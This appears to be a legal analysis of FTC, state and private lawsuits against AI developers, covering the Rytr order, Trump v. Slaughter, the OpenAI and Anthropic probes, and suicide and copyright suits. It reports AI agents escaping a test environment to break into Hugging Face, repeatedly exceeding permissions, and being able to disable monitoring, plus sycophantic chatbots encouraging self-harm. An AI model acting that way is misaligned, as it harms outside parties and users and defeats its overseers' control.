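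Cox Media Group told advertisers that its "Active Listening" service could target local ads using conversations picked up by smart devices, and that consumers had agreed to this. According to the FTC, the service never listened to conversations. Cox and two other firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The FTC (2026) made its orders final in August. Cox paid $880,000 and the other two firms paid $25,000 each. The FTC would have struggled to win that money in court, but a company may agree to pay simply to end a case.

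None of the companies in the table develops leading AI models. The closest the FTC has come to fining a large AI company is probably the $25 million Amazon agreed to pay in 2023 over children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. The agency could seek that penalty because the case fell under COPPA, the children's privacy law. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over data security and false statements ChatGPT made about real people, but it has brought no case.

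In September 2025 the agency began studying companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test these products for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. The FTC was using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone, which it had also used to examine cloud companies' stakes in AI developers. Such a study can produce a public report and leads for a later case, but not a penalty.

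### Should a toolmaker answer for its customers?

Rytr sold more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which drafted consumer reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people, and argued that it was also unfair to produce large numbers of reviews without regard for their accuracy. Rytr accepted an order barring it from selling any review-writing service.

The commissioners split three to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the FTC should not treat a tool as illegal just because someone might use it for fraud, warning that doing so "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle." Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, joined his statement and wrote her own. Both thought that a company deceives people only if it makes a false statement itself. According to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*,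 they argued that the FTC's theory would otherwise cover "pencils, paper, printers" and almost anything else a fraudster might use.

The best reply to comparing Rytr's review tool to a pencil is that the FTC alleged the tool added specific details its customers had never supplied. An honest reviewer may want help with wording, but a tool that invents details of an experience is mostly useful to people who never had it. The order also didn't restrict Rytr's other tools, so it posed little threat to AI writing in general.

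The case was weakest on Rytr's own conduct, because the complaint did not allege that the company knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use its tool to break the law. A narrower order requiring Rytr to stop its tool from inventing details or to act on signs of abuse would have been easier to defend than a complete ban.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders and to change or cancel any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, the agency set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. The FTC concluded that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5 and that the order therefore did nothing for consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025)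 reported that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, made the decision as the only two remaining members of the five-seat commission.

Under this reasoning, a developer is fairly safe from the FTC if it doesn't know that a customer is misusing its general-purpose model, and less safe if it has seen clear evidence of the misuse. The reasoning offers little protection when the developer runs the AI system itself, because there is no customer to blame.

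### The President's control over the FTC

The FTC had only two members partly because President Trump had removed its two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025. By statute, a President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Slaughter sued to get her job back.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause. In 1935, the Court regarded the agency's work as mostly legislative and judicial rather than executive.

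Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in federal court, all of which the Court considers uses of executive power. Roberts also relied on a debate in the first Congress in 1789, and on recent decisions that had undermined the 1935 case.

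In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution never mentions a general removal power and that the founding generation disagreed about it. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also criticized the majority for exempting the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection from removal in a separate ruling the same day. If the President must control executive power, it is hard to see why monetary policy should be an exception.

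The ruling lets a President fire an FTC commissioner who refuses to bring or drop a case, though it doesn't let him file a complaint himself. Commissioners know this, so he may never need to fire one. Supporters of the ruling can argue that voters now know whom to blame for the FTC's choices. The danger is that a company could escape a case by pleasing the White House, or attract one by annoying it. Presidential influence over the agency's AI cases is not new, since the Rytr reversal came six months before the ruling, but a commissioner who resists it no longer has any legal protection.

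Congress could respond by requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve a case, which would give any minority-party commissioners a say. It could also take back some of the FTC's powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers to an agency under the President's control, but he noted that a President would probably veto a bill to reduce them.

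Limited resources also affect which cases the FTC brings. It received about $426 million for each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. For 2026 it requested $383.6 million, which Alphabet takes in as revenue in a little over eight hours, and 1,100 full-time staff, down from about 1,300 employees in early 2025. The FTC must also pay for merger reviews, fraud cases and its monopoly cases against Meta and Amazon. Settling with a small firm like Workado takes far less work than a trial against a leading AI developer, which may be one reason the agency has reached so many settlements with small firms.

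### The proposed policy on accuracy

The policy statement that the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026 would also apply to the leading developers. The FTC reasons that secretly steering a system's answers deceives customers, because companies advertise their systems as tools that give the best answer possible within technical and financial limits.

An ordinary mistake is not deception under this theory, but misrepresenting how often the system makes mistakes can be. For example, a travel chatbot that quotes the wrong price for a hotel has made an ordinary mistake. But if the company claims that the chatbot picks the best hotels and has designed it to favor hotels that pay for placement, the company is deceiving its customers. It could avoid this by clearly disclosing the paid placement, though a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

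The harder cases concern state laws. The FTC warns that companies risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado passed its law mainly to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. If a developer adjusts a hiring tool because it rates equally qualified applicants differently by race, the FTC might call the adjustment a distortion even though Colorado could call it a correction.

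Disclosure may let a company satisfy both state law and the FTC. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the legal risk as arising when developers change outputs to follow state law without clearly saying so. If disclosure is not enough, a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides the state's, and a policy statement would not bind the court. Companies also have a financial reason to obey the state first if it can fine them for a first offense, because the FTC usually cannot.

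Critics see the proposal as a threat to free speech. EFF objects that the government may not be the arbiter of truth. This objection is strongest on political questions, where the FTC would have to decide which answer is accurate before accusing a company of distorting it. A developer's choices about how a model handles such questions also resemble an editor's, which the First Amendment generally protects. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post warned at the time that the plan would make the FTC a "great national nanny," and Congress then curbed the agency's powers.

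The FTC can answer that it would judge only whether the product matches the company's description of it. This argument is convincing for the travel chatbot, since the law has never protected false advertising, but much less so when the company has promised only that its product is "helpful" or "objective" and the government disagrees with the product's answers about politics.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

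On September 25, 2026, exactly two years after his Rytr dissent, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a security test and the test leads to a hack, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. This position is compatible with his dissent, which objected to punishing a company for what its customers might do. OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and the harm had already occurred.

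On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but that a senior official said the break-in made it more urgent. The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used to investigate security incidents. METR is a nonprofit, so Section 5 may not apply to it, but the agency can still demand documents from it as a witness.

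A day earlier, leading AI companies had agreed at the White House to voluntary safety standards. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. The FTC would still have to show that the promise was material to customers, which is easier for a promise about their data than for one about internal safety tests.

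On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, which an agency spokesperson confirmed the next day (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi reported that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. With both sets, investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew, the kind of comparison that gave the states much of their case against Meta. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

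On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors before a stock market listing. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but named only Anthropic, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

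It is hard to know whether politics influenced the choice of targets. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the President's AI task force, and has publicly questioned AI companies' motives for seeking regulation. But the FTC sent document demands to OpenAI as well, and the security incidents alone were a good reason to investigate. The FTC has not announced a complaint against either company.

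### What the FTC could collect

Suppose the FTC proves that a developer told subscribers its AI agents could not exceed the permissions they were given, although its own tests had found that the agents often did. Three million subscribers each paid $20 a month for six months, a total of $360 million.

If the developer were OpenAI or Anthropic, it would owe no fine for this breach of Section 5, because neither company is under a public FTC order. The FTC could try to recover the $360 million through the slow Section 19 process, using the developer's internal tests as proof of dishonesty. The developer would argue that customers still got a useful product, so a full refund would exceed their loss.

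If the subscriptions renewed automatically, the FTC could seek a fine by also proving a breach of ROSCA, as it set out to do against Amazon. Amazon's $1 billion penalty was about $29 for each of the 35 million customers eligible for refunds. At that rate, the developer would pay about $86 million.

The FTC's powers are less suited to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agency cannot claim damages on Hugging Face's behalf, so the company would have to sue for its own losses. To win an unfairness case, the FTC might show that the attack exposed users' data or disrupted a service they relied on. It could then seek an order requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests better, keep detailed logs and pay for outside audits.

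Such an order could matter more than any refund. It would let the FTC seek penalties for each later violation, and the developer might have to change how it tests every new model. But Facebook's $5 billion penalty came seven years after the FTC's first order against the company became final. If an AI case took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the models at issue several times by then.

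## What do the state lawsuits against OpenAI allege, and what could they yield?

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, accusing it of making false claims about safety. California also wants to hold the company responsible for losing control of its own AI agents. Unlike the FTC, states can usually seek penalties for a first offense. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. If a court finds that it did, the penalty could range from a few hundred thousand dollars to several billion, depending largely on what a judge counts as one violation.

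| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main claims | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Highlands County circuit court | Consumer-protection law, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per willful violation, plus damages |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | A local court in each state | Deception about safety, misuse of children's data | Depends on each state's law |
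| California | November 16 | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition, public nuisance | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, profits |

### Florida's suit and its request to stop new models

Florida attorney general James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's consumer-protection law, which allows penalties only for "willful" violations. To prove willfulness, the state need only show that OpenAI should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

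Florida is trying to make Altman pay personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and launched the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. In 2019, by contrast, the FTC released Facebook's executives from liability.

OpenAI responded that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognize acute distress, calm dangerous conversations and guide users toward real-world help, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. It also moved the case to federal court because Florida had relied on COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026). Florida's complaint, however, disclaims all federal claims and uses COPPA only as a standard for what is unfair under Florida law.

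In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). This is the most important ruling so far in any of the ten cases, though it decided only which court should hear the case. Other states may now find it easier to cite COPPA without ending up in federal court.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants the court to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company that wants rules that also bind its competitors has not necessarily agreed to stop alone.

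The request also goes well beyond the original complaint, which concerned ChatGPT's users and did not ask for a halt to development. Florida can reply that it accused OpenAI of inadequate safety testing from the start, and that independent guardrails would address this. But granting the request would still mean a county judge deciding how a California company builds models used worldwide. An order covering only what OpenAI offers in Florida would be easier to defend. The motion still appears to be pending.

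### What Florida and the eight states allege

The eight states that sued in October used the same lawyers and coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Like Florida, they mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite a broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ or 13+ age rating that OpenAI claimed for its app.

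This claim is stronger the more specific the promise is. OpenAI says safety is "core to our mission," which a court might dismiss as too vague to mislead anyone. It also advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." The states can test that statement against what ChatGPT told teenagers and what OpenAI knew about it.

The states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to make users dependent on it. They cite its imitation of human emotion and its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Florida also cites the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." That admission helps prove that the model was sycophantic, but the states will need other evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent.

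The claims about minors are simpler. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI collects data even from people without an account. A child who creates an account can enter a false date of birth. Montana is also suing under its own privacy law.

Several states object to dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida treats bad advice as evidence of false advertising, and none of its ten counts accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. It cites posts that promoted ChatGPT for managing health care, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." The FTC made a similar case against DoNotPay, whose chatbot was supposed to replace a lawyer. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT displays a warning that it makes mistakes. But Florida objects that the advertisements carried no such warning,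 and small print inside a product may not correct the impression that led someone to sign up.

The October suits cite OpenAI's loss of control over its agents, and Iowa has a separate count about how the company tests them. In response, OpenAI told the eight states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

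### California and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

California attorney general Rob Bonta sued over this and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control, and that it missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents were not necessarily all attacks on outsiders.

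California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can use the law against a misleading public statement without proving that any particular customer relied on the statement. The state can also challenge unsafe testing as an unfair practice, even if OpenAI never said anything false about the testing.

The other claim is public nuisance, a legal doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a typical example. The doctrine fits the Hugging Face break-in better than most consumer law, because the victims of a nuisance don't have to be customers of the company that causes it. A court can order the company to remove the danger and sometimes to pay for the cleanup.

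Courts disagree about how far this doctrine extends. California judges applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and in 2019 three of the companies settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it declined to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. Florida's nuisance claim, which is about a chatbot that people choose to use, faces this objection directly. California's claim is more like the factory, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

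California still has to show that the danger is continuing and unreasonable. The 80 incidents are evidence that it is continuing, as is OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Showing that the danger is unreasonable is harder because there is no settled standard for containing an experimental model. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. That is a fair complaint about who got sued, but a weak defense on the facts, because if every developer knew that agents could misbehave in this way, OpenAI could foresee it too.

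Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, published a technical report, and commissioned and published an independent one. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot about one incident and little about the others. The lawsuit also lets Bonta seek the documents through discovery.

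Much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures, so other developers may decide to disclose less. A court could make this less likely by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose promptly and fully.

### How many violations?

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Section 17206 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes that sum a maximum and does not define a violation. The possible total therefore varies enormously:

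| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each day a false statement stays online for a year | 365 | $912,500 |
| Each misled user | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The one-year period and the million users are assumptions. California has sued both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group, so each total would double if a court held both liable.

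California courts decide what counts as one violation based on the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the company repeated the conduct. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted the people who had heard the false sales pitch, rather than the false statements in it. Counting people works well when a seller speaks to one customer at a time, but is harder to apply to a website, where many visitors never read the statement at issue.

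In a case against the online retailer Overstock, a judge counted days instead, and the penalty for years of misleading price comparisons came to about $6.8 million. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted the misleading marketing materials that Johnson & Johnson circulated. An appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties but struck out roughly another $42 million for sales conversations, because the state had not proved what the salespeople said.

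These cases suggest that California will have trouble getting $2.5 billion. Probably few ChatGPT users have read what OpenAI published about how it isolates experimental models. The state would need to show how many people received the misleading statements, perhaps from records of page views or emails to customers. Violations would be easier to count if every subscriber had seen a false promise when signing up. For the unsafe testing itself, it is more natural to count incidents or days, and either count would give a trivial fine.

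A judge must also consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's assets and net worth. In the mesh case, the trial judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum.

Florida's claims about children could produce a large sum more easily. If 20,000 children under 13 used ChatGPT and each counted as one violation, the maximum at $10,000 per violation would be $200 million. Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Reaching $1 billion would require 100,000 violations, and Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. But the state would have to convince the court that OpenAI deceived each user separately.

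California is also seeking the profits from OpenAI's risky practices, Boone reported. Those profits may be hard to identify, because the tests did not bring in revenue. An order to isolate tests properly and submit to outside checks could matter much more to OpenAI than the fine, especially if it delayed new models.

### Is OpenAI in the same position as Meta?

The states settled with Meta for up to $17.1 billion in August, less than two months before the eight attorneys general sued OpenAI. Many of the claims against the two companies are similar. The ten states suing OpenAI have about 87 million people. At the rate Meta guaranteed, about $43 per resident, a settlement would be about $3.7 billion. At Meta's maximum rate, it would be about $5.2 billion.

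The states don't yet have the evidence to justify such a figure. The case against Meta relied on internal studies and an insider's testimony, whereas Florida's complaint draws heavily on news reports, warnings from former employees and OpenAI's own publications. Internal studies of dependence or harm among ChatGPT users could make the case much stronger, but the states would have to obtain them first.

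OpenAI also faces fewer states than Meta does. Meta could end nearly all the states' claims with one settlement, but a settlement with ten states would leave OpenAI open to lawsuits from the other forty. More states may join, and the current group already includes attorneys general from both parties.

The case against OpenAI is easier to prove than those against social media companies in one respect, because ChatGPT keeps transcripts. Social media may affect millions of teenagers slightly, and that effect is hard to separate from everything else in their lives. Florida's complaint against OpenAI names individual users, and a jury can read what the chatbot told them in the days before a death or a crime. Private plaintiffs have also sued over many of these incidents.

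But a transcript doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may already be in danger, and a killer might have found the same information elsewhere. In private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly denies responsibility for the criminal use of factual information and argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Both arguments could weaken Florida's negligence and product claims. They matter less to its deception claims, because Florida can win a penalty for a false safety promise without proving that the promise caused a death.

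OpenAI's free speech defense is also stronger against some claims than others. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so OpenAI will struggle to use it to defend an untrue claim about safety. It has a better argument when a state objects to what ChatGPT says, which could weaken Florida's challenge to the chatbot's use of the first person. Plaintiffs in the shooting cases are already contesting this defense. One told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its own conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

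Section 230 probably helps OpenAI less than it helped Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

### Separate suits in local courts

Florida and the eight October states chose to sue in nine separate state courts, which gives them nine chances to win. If each had a 20% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 87%. The real figure is lower because the complaints are so similar that a flaw in one may affect them all. Still, a verdict for OpenAI in Idaho would not bind a jury in Iowa, and a large verdict against it in any state would strengthen the others' settlement position.

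Local juries may also sympathize with local families, and each state keeps control of its own case. Penalties differ by state, and Iowa's consumer-fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation, 16 times California's maximum. The same 80 incidents could therefore cost $3.2 million there.

By suing separately, the states give up some of the bargaining power they would have as a single group. OpenAI can settle cheaply with the state that has the weakest case and cite that deal in negotiations with the others. It can also ask higher courts in several states to reject the same legal theory, and an early win would help it in other states even if it didn't bind courts there. Sharing lawyers saves the states money, but OpenAI still has far more to spend on nine sets of hearings than a small attorney general's office.

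Conflicting court orders could cause problems for everyone involved. One court might require ChatGPT to check every user's age, another might find the same checks too intrusive, and a third might bar ChatGPT from using the first person. OpenAI could adapt ChatGPT to each state at some cost, but it can't easily train its models under one set of safety rules for Florida and another for California. The Meta settlement avoided most of this problem by putting nearly all the states under one agreement. If the suits against OpenAI survive its motions to dismiss, both sides will have good reason to negotiate a similar agreement.

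## What has happened when private plaintiffs have sued AI developers?

Private plaintiffs have won one very large payment from an AI developer, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. People who blame chatbots for deaths and mental breakdowns have won some early rulings and a confidential settlement, but no jury appears to have decided such a case yet. Character.AI, one of the developers they sued, went bankrupt in October 2026, so anyone with a claim against it must compete with its other creditors.

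| Case | Filed | Allegation | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI and related California suits | From August 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to suicides, delusions and a killing | Judge appointed lead lawyers in August 2026 |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | December 2025 | ChatGPT drove a man to kill his mother and himself | Judge refused to pause the case in April 2026 |
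| Authors v. Anthropic | August 2024 | Anthropic copied pirated books | $1.5bn settlement, final approval in July 2026 |

### The Garcia case

Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and sometimes therapists. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

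The company asked the court to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted in George Mason University's (2026) slides on chatbot liability, it compared the suit to earlier, unsuccessful ones over music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service like Character.AI, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company had broken.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared" to call the chatbots' output speech "at this stage," according to an AP report republished by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. That ruling was narrower than the one reported in Mealey's' *Judge* (2025), which said she had found that chatbot output was not protected speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, so part of its free speech defense remained. In Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in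 Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers welcomed that Google and the founders remained defendants.

The defendants settled with Garcia in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The free speech group FIRE, which thinks Conway's analysis was cursory, notes in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

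### Raine and the coordinated suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the Raines allege that GPT-4o made Adam dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions.

OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

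In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordination proceeding no. 5431. One judge can now manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action. Five of the eight cases in the original coordination request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

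OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. By August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

Plaintiffs are still filing cases. Bernard and Hendrix count four suits in October that the lawyers expect will join the group, and a separate proposed class action over children's data.

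Private plaintiffs can sometimes get help much faster when they ask for a court order instead of money. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order placed little burden on OpenAI because it had already suspended the account.

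### Is a chatbot a product?

If a chatbot is a product, a family can win by proving that a defect in it caused the harm. They do not have to prove that the company was careless, as they usually would if the chatbot were a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, while a chatbot's gloomy opinion about life looks more like an idea. But the developer's training also shaped the chatbot's tendency to express that opinion. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI therefore focus, as the states do, on features that affect many conversations, such as ChatGPT's sycophancy.

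Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the families can sue for negligence. They would then need evidence of what OpenAI knew and which precautions it rejected, which would make their case slower and more expensive to prove.

### Is its output protected speech?

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong to doubt that a chatbot's words are speech, because users read them much as they read a book, and a government that could freely punish chatbot output could control what people learn from it. A critic of the lawsuits said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that creators should not have to fear a jury because "a tiny fraction of the audience" behaves harmfully.

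Unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer and cannot detect that one of them is suicidal, a chatbot responds to what a particular person has just told it, and its developer can program it to stop. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law that the Constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The free-speech defense is therefore stronger for a chatbot's general opinions than for messages encouraging a distressed child to commit suicide.

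### Who or what caused the harm?

Causation may be the hardest issue for the families. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in causing an injury, but it need not be the only cause. A jury can also reduce an award when the victim was partly at fault. If the jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 70% of the fault to the person who died, the company would owe $3 million.

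A California law passed in 2025 bars developers from using the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Several plaintiffs suing OpenAI cite the law, according to Aesop Academy (2026). OpenAI can still argue that something other than ChatGPT caused a death, as it does in the Raine case.

That argument will be harder to make about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family sued in October 2026. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. OpenAI may still find other causes once it can question witnesses.

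When a user attacks someone else, the dispute is often about what the developer knew. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It will struggle to make the same argument about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Edelson PC, which also represents victims' families there, alleges that OpenAI's safety staff reviewed the attacker's account eight months earlier and urged the company to notify the police, but leaders overruled them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologized.

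If courts hold developers liable only when they knew of a danger, a developer that monitors its users closely takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't monitor them. A duty to monitor users reasonably would remove this incentive to avoid monitoring, but companies would also read more private conversations.

In another unusual claim, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT drove him to it. His mother's estate is suing separately in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the son's case, doubting that the mother's would resolve it, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). OpenAI may therefore have to defend two lawsuits over the same conversations.

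### Why Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and a group of authors sued it in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He then certified a class of authors and publishers. Anthropic agreed to settle before the trial planned for December.

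The settlement covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 for each, before legal fees and costs. A book's sole rights holder would get that full amount, while an author who splits it equally with a publisher would get about $1,550. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025), and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

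As in the Flo case, the plaintiffs could claim sums set by statute without proving their individual losses. US copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 per registered work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. For 482,000 books, the minimum was about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum, or about 2% of the maximum.

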